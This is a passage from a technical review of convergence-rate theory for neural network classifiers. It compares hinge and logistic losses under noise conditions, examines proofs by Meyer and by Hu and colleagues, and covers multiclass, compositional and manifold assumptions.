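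Kim and colleagues assume nothing about the input density in this theorem, so the right comparison for their rate is Audibert and Tsybakov's rate for densities that may fall to zero. A density that stays above a positive constant improves the rate for plug-in classifiers, but not the rate that this proof gives for networks.

The theorem covers only networks whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, which is unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues (2025) noted that practical training does not usually control the size of the outputs, and they obtained the same exponent and log³ n factor without this restriction. Their proof cuts off large outputs only in the analysis, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

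### How much of the boundary shortfall is real

The network exponent falls short of the usual formula entirely because the boundary calculation counts a misclassified strip at its full volume. If η approaches 1/2 gradually at the boundary, so that |2η − 1| is of order v^(1/α) at distance v, then misclassifying a strip of volume δ adds only about δ^(1+1/α) to the excess risk, rather than δ. Balancing this smaller term against the same estimation error gives the usual formula, β(α + 1)/(β(α + 2) + (d − 1)α).

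Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion, observing that a larger α reduces the estimation error but makes the approximation error harder to control, because 1 + 1/α falls towards 1. The estimation error is largest where the two classes are hardest to tell apart, and the approximation error is largest where they are most distinct. A boundary can include both kinds of region, and a single network with one overall size then has to handle both.

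Kim and colleagues left open whether the hinge loss causes the shortfall, but the calculation suggests that it does not. If the learner minimised the number of training errors instead, a strip of volume δ could still add as much as δ to the error, and the estimation error would have the same exponent. The shortfall is also not peculiar to networks, since Hu and colleagues report that Hamm and Steinwart, in 2020, described the same exponent as the "best known rates" for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that combines measures of similarity to the training examples and is usually trained with the hinge loss.

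A proof that assumes only the noise condition cannot use the smaller bound, because that condition allows η to jump at the boundary. Such jumps also cause the hard-margin cap, so the network exponent should be compared with the smaller of the usual formula and the cap. The table gives all of these for the two cases in the previous section, with several values of α.

| α | Network, β = 4, d = 3 | Minimax, β = 4, d = 3 | Network, β = 2, d = 11 | Usual formula, β = 2, d = 11 | Minimax, β = 2, d = 11 |
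|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.154 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.629 | 0.647 | 0.164 | 0.177 | 0.167 |
| ∞ | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

In three dimensions, the usual formula gives the minimax exponent, so the network bound's entire shortfall from that formula is a gap from the best achievable rate. With α = 1, cutting the network bound to a tenth takes 100 times as much data, whereas the minimax rate requires 56 times as much. In eleven dimensions, the network exponent is 0.154 and the usual formula gives 0.25, but most of this shortfall disappears when the comparison is with the minimax exponent, because no method can guarantee more than 0.167 over the same class. A tenfold reduction takes 3.2 million times as much data under the network bound, compared with a million times at the minimax rate.

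The general pattern is easiest to see in the reciprocal of the exponent, because a tenfold reduction takes 10^(1/r) times as much data. With ρ = (d − 1)/β, the reciprocals are

network bound: 1 + ρ + 1/(α + 1),

hard-margin cap: 1 + ρ,

usual formula: 1 + (1 + αρ)/(α + 1).

The network bound exceeds the usual formula by ρ/(α + 1) and the cap by 1/(α + 1), and its shortfall relative to the minimax rate is the smaller of the two. For each tenfold reduction, the network bound therefore requires at most 10^(1/(α+1)) times as much data as the minimax rate. This factor is never more than 10, however large d is, and it approaches 1 as α grows. For small colour photographs with β = 2 and α = 1, the network exponent and the cap are both 0.00065 to two significant figures. Almost all of the curse of dimensionality in this bound comes from the problem as posed, so a sharper analysis of networks could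 remove very little of it.

This corrects two comparisons in the literature. Kim and colleagues compare their rate only with Tsybakov's lower bound, which makes the rate look worse than it is when β is below d − 1. They also describe Mammen and Tsybakov's estimators as slower than theirs in that range, but Mammen and Tsybakov's search over all boundary fragments reaches the cap there, so its guarantee is slightly better than the network's for every finite α. The network still has a practical advantage, because gradient descent can at least approximately carry out the minimisation.

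### The logistic loss and the square root

The theory is harder for the logistic loss, which most practitioners use. The log-odds that minimise it are infinite where η is 0 or 1, so no network with finite outputs can approximate them uniformly. Earlier analyses therefore either proved very slow rates or assumed that the log-odds stay bounded, which excludes inputs whose label is certain.

Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2024), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, removed this restriction. Their approximating network first estimates η, then clips the estimate to keep it slightly away from 0 and 1, and finally computes the log-odds of the clipped value. The clipping becomes milder as n grows, and the largest allowed output grows like log n. Assuming only that η has smoothness β, they proved that the excess logistic risk is at most of order

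((log n)^5/n)^(β/(β+d)).

The excess logistic risk is the trained network's expected logistic loss minus the lowest possible value. A lower bound shows that no method can improve the exponent β/(β + d).

A version of the bump argument explains this exponent. Suppose η is either 0 or a small number ξ in the middle of a cell of side h, where smoothness limits ξ to about h^β. The cell holds about n·h^d examples, and the learner can tell the two cases apart only if at least one of them has label 1, which is unlikely when n·h^d·ξ is below about 1. Confusing the two cases raises the logistic risk by about ξ, and the largest ξ the learner is likely to miss is n^(−β/(β+d)).

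In this construction the learner makes no classification error, because label 0 is the better prediction in both cases. The logistic loss still penalises it for misjudging how rare label 1 is, although this does not affect the choice of label. For the same reason, the noise condition, which restricts η near 1/2 but not near 0 or 1, does not generally help with logistic risk.

Zhang and colleagues bounded classification error by applying the general square-root conversion, which halves the exponent from β/(β + d) to β/(2β + 2d). Without a noise assumption, the minimax exponent for classification is β/(2β + d), and the hinge-loss bound matches it up to logarithmic factors.

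These two rates explain why the conversion cannot have a power larger than 1/2. If the power were 2/3, then for d = 11 and β = 22 the logistic exponent of 22/33 would give a classification exponent of 0.444. But no method can exceed the minimax exponent, which is 22/55, or 0.4. A large enough β rules out any other power above 1/2 in the same way.

The noise condition improves the conversion by raising the power from 1/2 to (α + 1)/(α + 2), so the classification exponent becomes β(α + 1)/((α + 2)(β + d)). The next table compares this exponent with the hinge-loss exponent for smooth η. The data factor is again the factor by which the sample size must grow to cut the bound to a tenth.

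| Case | Hinge exponent | Data factor | Logistic exponent | Data factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4, d = 3, α = 0 | 0.364 | 560 | 0.286 | 3,200 |
| β = 4, d = 3, α = 1 | 0.533 | 75 | 0.381 | 420 |
| β = 2, d = 11, α = 0 | 0.133 | 32 million | 0.077 | 10 trillion |
| β = 2, d = 11, α = 1 | 0.235 | 18,000 | 0.103 | 5.6 billion |

Zhang and colleagues describe their classification rate as fairly close to optimal, especially when β is much larger than d. It is close in that range, but for high-dimensional inputs the exponent is only about half the optimal one. At every finite α, the logistic bound requires 10^(d/β) times as much data as the hinge bound for each tenfold reduction in error. This factor is 5.6 in the three-dimensional case and about 320,000 in the eleven-dimensional one. Unlike the shortfall for smooth boundaries, it grows without limit as d increases.

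The comparison does not prove that networks trained with the logistic loss classify worse, because the slower upper bound may be due to the proof rather than the method. In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues take the slower bound as a sign that the logistic loss is suboptimal. Their explanation is plausible. A network trained with this loss learns the value of η, when only whether η is above or below 1/2 matters for the label.

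The bound may be loose because its proof combines two worst cases that occur at different values of η. The logistic rate is slowest when η is close to 0 or 1, where classification is easy. The square root in the conversion is needed when η is close to 1/2, where the logistic loss behaves like squared error and an error of ξ in η raises the loss by only about ξ². A real problem may contain inputs of both kinds, but the proof applies the worst logistic rate and the worst conversion to all of them.

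The case of bounded log-odds supports this suspicion. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that networks trained with the logistic loss estimate smooth, bounded log-odds at the optimal rate in mean squared error. The corresponding error in η is of order n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. A classifier's excess risk is at most twice its average error in η, so these networks reach the minimax classification exponent for α = 0. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the logistic loss is suboptimal when class probabilities are not extreme. Given the result for bounded log-odds, their conjecture can hold only for positive α, where the noise condition speeds up the hinge-loss rate.

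Their experiments do not show a penalty either. There were nine comparisons, including the one on cats and dogs, using three sets of images and 50, 500 or 5,000 training examples per class. The average accuracies never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points, and the logistic loss had the higher accuracy in six of the nine. This is weak evidence about the conjecture, because most such images probably have class probabilities close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues have a separate theorem that gives the logistic loss a fast rate when most class probabilities are this extreme and few inputs lie near the boundary.

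### More than two classes

Image classifiers usually choose among many labels. Thijs Bos and Johannes Schmidt-Hieber analysed ReLU networks for K classes, assuming that the probability of each class is a function of the input with smoothness β. They measured error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the predicted class probabilities with the true ones and equals the excess logistic risk when K = 2. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the result, the expected divergence without any noise assumption is at most of order

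K^((β+3d)/(β+d)) · n^(−β/(β+d)) · log⁴ n.

Extra classes increase the prefactor but leave the exponent of n unchanged. The power of K in the prefactor lies between 1 and 3 and approaches 3 when d is much larger than β. With β = 2 and d = 11, the power is 2.69, so going from two classes to ten makes the bound 76 times as large. Because the exponent of n is only 2/13, offsetting that increase would take more than a trillion times as much data. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber give no matching lower bound, so the true effect of extra classes may be much smaller.

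They also proved faster rates under a condition that limits how often class probabilities take small positive values. This condition plays a role similar to the Tsybakov noise condition but is not equivalent to it when K = 2. It concerns probabilities near zero, where the divergence is hardest to control, whereas the Tsybakov condition concerns probabilities near 1/2. Their theorems do not cover the probability of choosing the wrong label, which leaves open how far the square-root penalty carries over to many classes.

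## Proofs that reach the best rate and the conditions they add

The bound that Kim and colleagues proved for smooth boundaries does not reach the rate given by the usual formula, because the noise condition allows η to jump at the boundary. Two later proofs obtain that rate for networks by limiting how fast η may move away from 1/2. Meyer posted one in July 2022 and published it in 2023. Hu and colleagues submitted the other to a journal the same month and published it in 2025. Each paper presents its result as the first of its kind.

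### The second balance

If the input density is bounded and |2η − 1| is at most of order v^(1/α) at a distance v from the boundary, misplacing the boundary by δ adds only about δ^((1+α)/α) to the excess risk instead of δ. The estimation error stays the same. For a network with W weights, δ is again about W^(−β/(d−1)), and setting the two errors equal gives

W^(−β(1+α)/((d−1)α)) = (W/n)^((α+1)/(α+2)).

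The factor α + 1 cancels, and the solution is W = n^((d−1)α/(β(α+2)+(d−1)α)). Substituting it into either side gives an excess risk of order n^(−r), with

r = β(α + 1) / (β(α + 2) + (d − 1)α).

This is the usual formula.

The new assumption also changes the best network size. With β = 2, d = 11, α = 1 and a million examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier balance gives a network with about 41,000 weights, which places the boundary to within 0.12 and guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.12. The new balance gives only about 5,600 weights. The boundary error rises to 0.18, but the bound on excess risk falls to 0.03 because either label is almost equally good close to the boundary. The learner can therefore accept a coarser boundary in exchange for having fewer weights to fit.

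The calculation relies on a two-sided condition on |2η − 1|. The noise condition keeps it from being too small, which controls the estimation error, and the added assumption keeps it from being too large, which controls the approximation error. Tsybakov and van de Geer used a two-sided condition in 2005 to reach the same formula without networks.

### Meyer's condition and theorems

Meyer allows the Bayes region to consist of several pieces, each in its own non-overlapping box. Inside each box, the region lies on one side of the graph of a smooth function, which may give any one coordinate in terms of the others. The input density must be bounded above. Tsybakov's noise condition must hold for every region that some network can define, meaning that the excess risk is at least a constant times D^κ, where D is the probability of disagreeing with the Bayes classifier and κ = (1 + α)/α.

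For κ above 1, Meyer adds an upper limit. Take a boundary point x in a piece whose boundary function gives coordinate j, and let y move away from x along that coordinate. There must be a function g of one variable such that

|2η(y) − 1| ≤ g(|y_j − x_j|)

whenever y is within a fixed distance of x. The function g may depend on x, but it must have smoothness κ − 1 with a common constant, and g and all its derivatives of order below κ − 1 must be zero at 0. By Taylor's theorem, g(v) is then at most a constant times v^(κ−1), which is v^(1/α). In the hard-margin case, κ = 1, there is no such requirement.

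If the noise condition holds for some κ, it also holds for every larger κ, whereas if the upper limit holds for some κ, it also holds for every smaller κ. Where inputs are plentiful near the boundary, only one κ can satisfy both, so Meyer describes the added limit as a requirement for the "correct noise exponent". Within the limit, η can still be highly discontinuous near the boundary, which Meyer regards as essential because a smooth η leads to different rates.

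Meyer points out that, unless κ = 1, almost no class of distributions satisfies the more obvious condition that the excess risk is at most a constant times D^κ. Suppose the error is a spike with height h above the boundary and a base of area w. Then D is about hw, and the excess risk is about w·h^κ. As the spike narrows, D^κ shrinks faster than the excess risk, so no constant is large enough. Tsybakov and van de Geer avoid this by comparing the excess risk with the greatest height of the error instead of with D. For a single boundary fragment, Meyer's limit implies theirs, because integrating t^(1/α) from 0 to the error's height v gives a multiple of v^κ.

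Meyer's learner minimises the number of training errors over sparse networks with rounded weights. The depth of the networks and the number of binary digits in each weight grow like log n. If the boundary functions have smoothness β and ρ = (d − 1)/β, the expected excess risk over all distributions that meet the conditions is at most of order

(log n)^(2κ/ρ) · n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−1)).

The power of n is the usual formula written in terms of κ. This bound is a special case of a general theorem in which ρ can be any number such that networks with ε^(−ρ) weights, up to a logarithmic factor, approximate every boundary function to within ε. A separate lower bound shows that, for suitable constants, no method achieves a better power of n over the same class of distributions. Both bounds hold for every β and d. When β is below d − 1, the exponent exceeds the hard-margin cap. This is possible because the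 added condition excludes hard-margin distributions whenever κ is above 1.

Because the class is finite, Meyer can bound the error one region at a time. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that a given region with excess risk E does better on the training data than the best available one. For large enough E, that chance is at most about exp(−c·n·E^((2κ−1)/κ)). The logarithm of the number of regions is about W·log n, so with high probability the learner avoids every region for which n·E^((2κ−1)/κ) is well above W·log n. This gives the same estimation error as before, because (2κ − 1)/κ equals (α + 2)/(α + 1).

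The logarithmic factor can be large. With α = 1, its power is only 0.8 in the eleven-dimensional case, and with a prefactor of 1 the bound for a million examples is 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the earlier network bound. In the three-dimensional case with β = 4, however, the power is 8. At a million examples log⁸ n exceeds a billion, and the bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 10^24. This happens because Meyer makes the network small enough to cancel the logarithms in the estimation error, which increases the approximation error. Balancing the two errors with the logarithms included would give a bound of ((log² n)/n)^(κ/(2κ+ρ−1)), which is about 0.0075 for a million examples.

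The size of the network class also depends on κ and ρ, which are unknown in practice. Meyer believes an adaptive version is possible but notes the obstacle that the classes of distributions for different κ are not nested. Tsybakov and van de Geer's classifier does not require knowing either parameter. It builds the boundary from wavelets, which are localised waves of different widths, and adds a penalty for roughness to the count of training errors.

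### Separation that varies along the boundary

Meyer's conditions in effect require η to move away from 1/2 at the same rate along the whole boundary. Hu and colleagues allow this rate to vary. They assume the two classes are equally common and have bounded densities p and q, and they use |p − q| where Meyer uses |2η − 1|.

They first pair the noise condition, which gives an upper limit on the volume where |p − q| is at most t, with a reverse condition, N+, which gives a lower limit of the same form inside every region that contains part of the boundary. They state informally that networks attain the usual formula when the two exponents are equal. As printed, N+ uses the same constant for every region. No distribution with a finite exponent can satisfy this, because a small enough region has less volume than the limit requires, but their proof lets the constant depend on the region. They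 consider equal exponents along a whole boundary too strong an assumption and replace it with a local one.

Their local exponent K(x) describes the separation at a boundary point x. If |p − q| grows like t^(1/K) at a vertical distance t from x, then K(x) = K. Formally, it is the supremum of the values k for which |p − q| divided by t^(1/k) has a positive limit as t goes to 0. A difference that crosses zero at a steady slope has K = 1, and a jump has K = ∞. Two conditions govern K:

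- M1: for some constants C and ε, every boundary point x and every t between 0 and ε satisfy t^(1/K(x))/C ≤ |p − q| ≤ C·t^(1/K(x)).
- M2: K is Hölder continuous, meaning that K(x) and K(x′) differ by at most a constant times a positive power of the distance between x and x′.

When K is constant, the upper half of M1 is essentially Meyer's condition. M2 allows K to vary gradually, but it excludes boundaries where η jumps in some places and changes gradually in others, because K would have to go from infinite to finite.

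Their Theorem 5 concerns a part of the cube where K lies between a smallest value α₋ and a largest value α₊. A network of the right size that minimises the number of training errors there has a rate exponent of

β(α₋ + 1) / (β(α₋ + 2) + (d − 1)·α₊·(α₋ + 1)/(α₊ + 1)),

up to logarithmic factors. The reciprocal separates the two influences:

1 + 1/(α₋ + 1) + ρ·α₊/(α₊ + 1).

The smallest value, α₋, enters the bound through the estimation error, and the largest, α₊, enters through the approximation error. If α₊ equals α₋, the usual formula gives the exponent. If α₊ can be arbitrarily large, the last term approaches ρ and the exponent falls to that of Kim and colleagues. Under Theorem 5, the difference between the two rates therefore comes entirely from uneven separation.

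### One small network per cell

To avoid fitting one network to both extremes of K, Hu and colleagues divide each of the first d − 1 coordinates into M = log n intervals, which cuts the cube into M^(d−1) columns. A separate small network estimates the boundary in each column. These networks run in parallel inside one large, sparsely connected network, and the learner minimises the total number of training errors.

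This requires the minimiser of the total error to also minimise the error within each column. The small networks therefore switch off outside their own columns, through transition strips about 1/n² wide. With probability approaching 1, no training example falls in any strip, so the columns do not interfere with one another. M2 then makes K nearly constant within a column. If K has bounded slope, it varies by about 1/log n across a column. This change in the exponent changes the bound by only a constant factor, because n^(1/log n) = e. The usual formula therefore holds in each column with that column's value of K.

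In high dimensions, there are far too many columns to be practical. With d = 11 and n = 1 million examples, there are about 250 billion columns, and they outnumber the examples until n reaches about 3 × 10^15. The bound for the combined classifier also contains the factor (log n)^(d+3), which is about 10^16 for the same d and n.

Theorem 9 gives the rate for the whole classifier, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is the usual formula with α replaced by the smallest value of K on the boundary. Hu and colleagues call this rate optimal because it matches their lower bound. It holds if and only if β is at least d − 1.

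### Strong separation can be the bottleneck

The excess risk of the combined classifier is the sum of the excess risks on its columns, so the column where the risk shrinks most slowly determines the rate. When β is below d − 1, the exponent in the usual rate formula falls as the noise exponent K grows, so the risk shrinks most slowly on the columns with the largest K.

The last step of the proof bounds every column's rate by the rate for the smallest K. This is valid only if β is at least d − 1, which neither the theorem nor the proof assumes. The related condition ρ < 1 appears only in a later remark about keeping the network's weights bounded. When β is below d − 1, the proof supports only the exponent for the largest K.

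No other proof could establish the stated rate for a non-constant K. The bump construction for lower bounds also works when the bumps occupy only a patch of the boundary where K is close to its largest value. In each resulting problem, |p − q| can satisfy M1 by growing like t^(1/K) at distance t from that problem's own boundary and returning to a common profile about two bump heights away. The usual calculation then shows that no method can guarantee a better exponent than the one for the largest K.

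The same construction fills a gap in the paper's lower bound. The distributions in the paper's proof satisfy the ordinary noise condition but violate M1, because their densities jump at the boundary. With the gap filled, the minimax exponent under M1 and M2 is the smaller of the exponents for the smallest and largest K, up to logarithmic factors.

The table shows the effect when the smallest K is 1 and the largest varies. "One network" is the exponent from Theorem 5 applied to the whole cube, and "slowest column" is the exponent the divided classifier achieves.

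| Largest K | One network, β = 4, d = 3 | Slowest column, β = 4, d = 3 | One network, β = 2, d = 11 | Theorem 9 as stated, β = 2, d = 11 | Slowest column, β = 2, d = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.207 | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 0.522 | 0.571 | 0.176 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.571 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.172 |

In three dimensions Theorem 9 is correct, and dividing the cube removes the whole penalty for uneven separation. In eleven dimensions most of the penalty remains. With a largest K of 5, a tenfold reduction in the bound requires about 460,000 times as much data with one network and 220,000 times as much with the divided classifier, while Theorem 9 implies a factor of only 10,000.

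Dividing the cube lowers the reciprocal of the rate's exponent by 1/(α₋ + 1) − 1/(α₊ + 1), multiplied by ρ if ρ is below 1. This decrease is always less than 1, so the factor by which the sample must grow to cut the error bound tenfold shrinks by less than a factor of 10, however large d is.

Theorem 9 therefore holds in essentially the same narrow range as Tsybakov's upper bound. The simulation by Hu and colleagues, which uses two inputs and a cosine-shaped boundary, falls within that range. Their extension to boundary functions with simpler structure repeats the faulty step, with an effective dimension in place of d − 1.

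### How much the added conditions are worth

Both papers analyse the classifier that minimises the error count, and neither gives a practical way to find it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not guide optimisation, and they leave surrogate losses for future work.

No one can check the conditions on η on real data either, as Hu and colleagues concede for natural images, because K(x) describes behavior arbitrarily close to a boundary whose position is unknown. For example, if |2η − 1| grows like v^(1/10), where v is the distance from the boundary, it already reaches 0.5 at a distance of 0.001. This growth gives a noise exponent of 10, while a jump at the boundary gives a hard margin, but telling them apart would require many examples within 0.001 of the boundary.

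For images, the improvement over the earlier bound is small if α is as large as many authors expect. When d is much larger than β, the exponent in the usual formula is about (α + 1)/α times the earlier network exponent. This factor is 2 when α = 1 but only 1.1 when α = 10.

Networks can sometimes reach the best rate without the added conditions. The proofs measure the richness of a network class by its number of weights, which does not account for how many of its regions have smooth boundaries, so they need the conditions. When β exceeds d − 1, Tsybakov's finite net of regions attains the formula's rate under the noise condition alone. Replacing each region in the net with a network that approximates it to within the net's spacing gives a contrived class of networks that is no richer than the net and has the same rate. Nobody trains networks by searching such a class, but its existence shows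 that the shortfall comes from the choice of class and the way the proofs measure its richness.

### Whether the hinge loss causes the shortfall

The second balance also helps with the question Kim and colleagues left open, because both of its ingredients are available for the hinge loss.

The excess hinge risk E of a network f with outputs between −1 and 1 is the average of |f − f*|·|2η − 1|, where f* is the Bayes classifier. The upper limit on |2η − 1| therefore reduces the approximation error in the same way as when the learner minimizes the number of classification errors instead of the hinge loss.

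For the estimation error, the variation in the loss must shrink along with E. Zhang and colleagues derive this by splitting the inputs at a threshold t. The average squared difference between the losses of f and f* is at most the average of |f − f*|². Inputs with |2η − 1| ≤ t have probability at most C·t^α, and |f − f*|² is at most 4 there. On the remaining inputs, |f − f*|² is at most 2|f − f*|, which is less than 2|f − f*|·|2η − 1|/t, and the average of this is at most 2E/t. The total is at most

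4C·t^α + 2E/t.

Choosing t = E^(1/(α+1)) makes the bound of order E^(α/(α+1)), which gives the estimation error (W/n)^((α+1)/(α+2)) used in the balance. This step needs only the ordinary noise condition. Under a two-sided condition, a network that minimises the hinge loss therefore attains the usual formula up to logarithmic factors. None of these papers states this as a theorem, but it follows from the proof by Kim and colleagues with one change to the approximation step.

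Newer work that does not assume the upper limit on |2η − 1| still gets the slower exponent. In *Statistical learnability of smooth boundaries via pairwise binary classification*, Waida and Kanamori (2025) study learning from pairs of inputs that have no class labels, only a label for whether the pair came from a joint distribution of similar pairs or from independent draws. They train with the hinge loss under a one-sided noise condition and bound the error in the estimated regions by order n^(−β/((2κ−1)β+κ(d−1))), up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying this exponent by κ, to convert from disagreement to excess risk, gives the exponent of Kim and colleagues. The match is expected, since both results build on the same general risk bound.

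*Rate-Optimal Neural Boundary Detection from Unlabeled Noisy Images* (Kim and Ohn, 2026) proves a near-optimal rate for networks that find the outline of an object in a noisy two-dimensional image. The input is a pixel's position, so d = 2 however many pixels the image has, and the observation is the pixel's brightness. The method compares each brightness with a threshold to create a provisional label, then trains a network on these labels with a weighted hinge loss. For outlines made of pieces with smoothness β, possibly with corners, the area the network misclassifies is at most of order n^(−β/(β+1))·log n with high probability. This is the minimax rate for boundaries in two dimensions, up to the logarithm.

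But the result assumes a hard margin. The probability that a pixel's brightness exceeds the threshold must differ by a fixed amount between pixels inside and outside the object, and the loss weights must place the decision point between the two probabilities. With a hard margin and d = 2, the 2018 bound already had the exponent β/(β + 1). The theorem thus extends an optimal hinge-loss rate to images without labels, but it does not cover finite noise exponents, where the slower and faster rates differ.

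## Guarantees that depend on structure rather than input dimension

Every exponent for a smooth problem contains d or d − 1, and the lower bounds show that no method can remove it when smoothness is the only assumption. Theorists have replaced d with much smaller numbers by adding assumptions about how the label depends on the inputs or where in the cube the inputs lie.

### Class probabilities built in stages

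Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that η is a composition of q + 1 stages. Each stage turns one list of numbers into another, starting from the input and ending with η(x). Each entry in a new list is either a function with smoothness β of at most d* entries in the previous list, or the maximum of some entries in that list. Computing a maximum adds very little to the size of a ReLU network, because max(a, b) equals b + max(0, a − b).

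A 32-by-32 colour photograph could fit this description with d* = 4. The first stage would merge the three colour values of each pixel into one number. Each of the next five stages would merge two-by-two blocks, until a single value remained. Together, the six stages would use all 3,072 inputs and contain 1,365 component functions, each taking at most four numbers.

The rate follows from the earlier calculation for smooth η, with one extra step. With W weights per component, a network approximates each component to within about W^(−β/d*). An error made in an early stage then passes through the later ones. If β is at least 1, each later stage multiplies the error by at most a constant. If β is below 1, a later stage can turn an error of ε into one of order ε^β, which is larger. After q later stages, the error in η is of order W^(−B/d*), where

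B = β·min(1, β)^q

acts as an effective smoothness. Balancing approximation against estimation as before gives the exponent

(α + 1)B / (d* + (α + 2)B).

With d* = 4, β = 1 and α = 1, the exponent is 2/7, or about 0.286. Without the staged structure, the same β and α give 0.00065 for 3,072 inputs. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about 3,200 times as much data with the staged structure and about 10^1537 times as much without it. The theorem has (log³ n)/n in place of 1/n, so with a prefactor of 1 the structured bound for a million examples is 0.18 rather than the 0.02 that 1/n would give.

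The number of stages does not affect the exponent when β is at least 1, but more stages greatly reduce it for rougher components. With β = 1/2 and six stages, B is 1/64 and the exponent drops to 0.008.

This loss is unavoidable because the lower bound has the same exponent. The proof of the lower bound adds small bumps to a function of d* coordinates. When β is below 1, it then passes them through later stages of the form x^β, which enlarge them as much as the smoothness condition allows. The bound holds even if the input density has an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues leave open what happens if the density also stays above a positive constant, a condition that gives plug-in classifiers faster convergence rates in the unstructured case.

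Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that the excess logistic risk has the optimal exponent B/(d* + B) under the same assumption, which is 0.2 in the example. Converting this to a bound on classification error takes a square root, which halves the exponent to 0.1, compared with 0.167 for the hinge loss without a noise condition.

### Finding the relevant inputs

The inputs each component depends on are not known in advance, but identifying them requires few extra examples. There are at most d^(d*) ways to choose d* inputs out of d, and the logarithm of that number is d*·log d, or about 32 for four inputs out of 3,072. This is negligible compared with a million examples.

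Wang and Shang (2023), in *Minimax Optimal High-Dimensional Classification using Deep Neural Networks*, used this to let the number of inputs grow exponentially with a power of n. They assume a staged η without maxima, in which each stage has its own smoothness and number of variables, and the slowest stage determines the exponent r. For a network trained with the hinge loss, the excess risk is at most of order

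((log³ n + log² n · log d)/n)^r,

multiplied by the constant from the noise condition, which may itself grow as fast as log d. If that constant stays fixed and r is 2/7, then at a million examples, going from 3,072 inputs to a billion makes the bound only 14% larger. If log d grows like n^ε, the exponent falls from r to (1 − ε)r.

Wang and Shang also state a lower bound with (log d)/n in place of 1/n, which would make their rate optimal up to powers of log n. The proof does not support the factor log d. All the hard problems it constructs depend on the same few coordinates, so extra inputs do not make them harder, and the bump size used in the proof gives 1/(n·log d) instead. Extra inputs probably increase the error less than the upper bound suggests. Choosing the inputs should add log d once for each variable a component depends on, whereas the upper bound adds it for every weight in the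 network.

The assumption also limits how many inputs matter. Wang and Shang explain that the ratio of the two class densities can involve only finitely many interactions among small groups of variables. For two Gaussian classes, the inverse covariance matrices can differ in only a bounded number of entries, and a similar limit applies to the term that involves the means. The assumption might suit a disease that depends on a few genes out of thousands, but it suits photographs less well because an object can appear anywhere, so nearly every pixel matters for some image.

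### Structured boundaries and pictures

Hu and colleagues make the staged assumption about the boundary function b instead of η. If β* and d* are the effective smoothness and the number of variables of the slowest stage, the exponent is

β*(α + 1) / (β*(α + 2) + d*α),

which is the usual formula with d* in place of d − 1. Their example is an additive boundary, b(x) = g_1(x_1) + … + g_{d−1}(x_{d−1}). Each g depends on one variable. The final sum reads d − 1 numbers, but it is infinitely smooth and so does not slow learning. The effective dimension is therefore 1. With β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is 4/7, or 0.571, for three inputs or 3,072.

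The earlier flaw for uneven separation also affects this proof, but it is harmless when β* is at least d*. For additive boundaries, β ≥ 1 is enough. The logarithms are a more serious problem, because the divided classifier's number of non-zero weights includes the factor (log n)^d, which is about 10^3503 with 3,072 inputs and a million examples. The curse of dimensionality therefore remains in the logarithmic factor, though not in the exponent of n. A single network avoids this factor but, as before, needs even separation along the whole boundary to achieve that exponent.

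Hu and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and concede that composition may not be the best description of natural data. An additive boundary seems especially unlikely for photographs, because its function allows no interaction between pixels.

Michael Kohler and colleagues designed the hierarchical max-pooling model for images. In this model, η is the maximum of several functions, roughly one for each part of the image where the object might be. Each function combines its inputs four at a time through several stages, much like the photograph example above. Zhang and colleagues report that the convolutional networks in this analysis, trained with the logistic loss, have a classification exponent equal to the smaller of β/(4β + 8) and 1/8 when β is at least 1.

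Because the model is a special case of the staged assumption with d* = 4, its optimal exponent without a noise condition is at least β/(2β + 4). For β = 1, this gives 1/6, while the exponent proved for convolutional networks is 1/12. A tenfold reduction in excess error therefore takes a million times as much data at the optimal rate and a trillion times as much under the convolutional bound. For very smooth components, the two exponents are about 1/2 and 1/8. The gap comes from the cruder fluctuation argument mentioned earlier and the square-root conversion, so it isn't evidence that convolutional networks learn such functions slowly.

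### Surfaces, Barron boundaries and teacher networks

Another way to remove d is to restrict the inputs. Photographs of one object taken from different positions and angles vary in only a few ways, so they lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the input space. If the surface has dimension m, a grid of cells of side h needs only about h^(−m) cells to cover it, and each holds about n·h^m examples instead of n·h^d. The trade-off between cell size and sampling error then depends on m rather than d.

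Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional classifiers can avoid the curse even when the inputs lie near such a surface rather than exactly on it. This matters because real images contain noise. The network classes they study include fully connected networks, and the theory covers the hinge and logistic losses, among others.

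Learning is still slow on a surface of moderate dimension. If 20 simply replaces d in the formula for smooth η, with β = 1 and α = 1, the exponent is 0.087, and a tenfold reduction takes about 320 billion times as much data. The assumption has one practical advantage over composition, because researchers can estimate the dimension of a set of images without knowing η.

A Barron function is a sum of waves for which the total of amplitude times frequency is finite. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that a network with N units in one hidden layer can approximate such a function to within a constant times 1/√N. The power of N does not depend on the number of inputs. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, applied this to classifiers whose boundaries locally follow the graph of a Barron function, without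 requiring a gap between the two classes. The classifier jumps at the boundary, so it is not a Barron function, but a network can approximate the boundary first and then add the jump.

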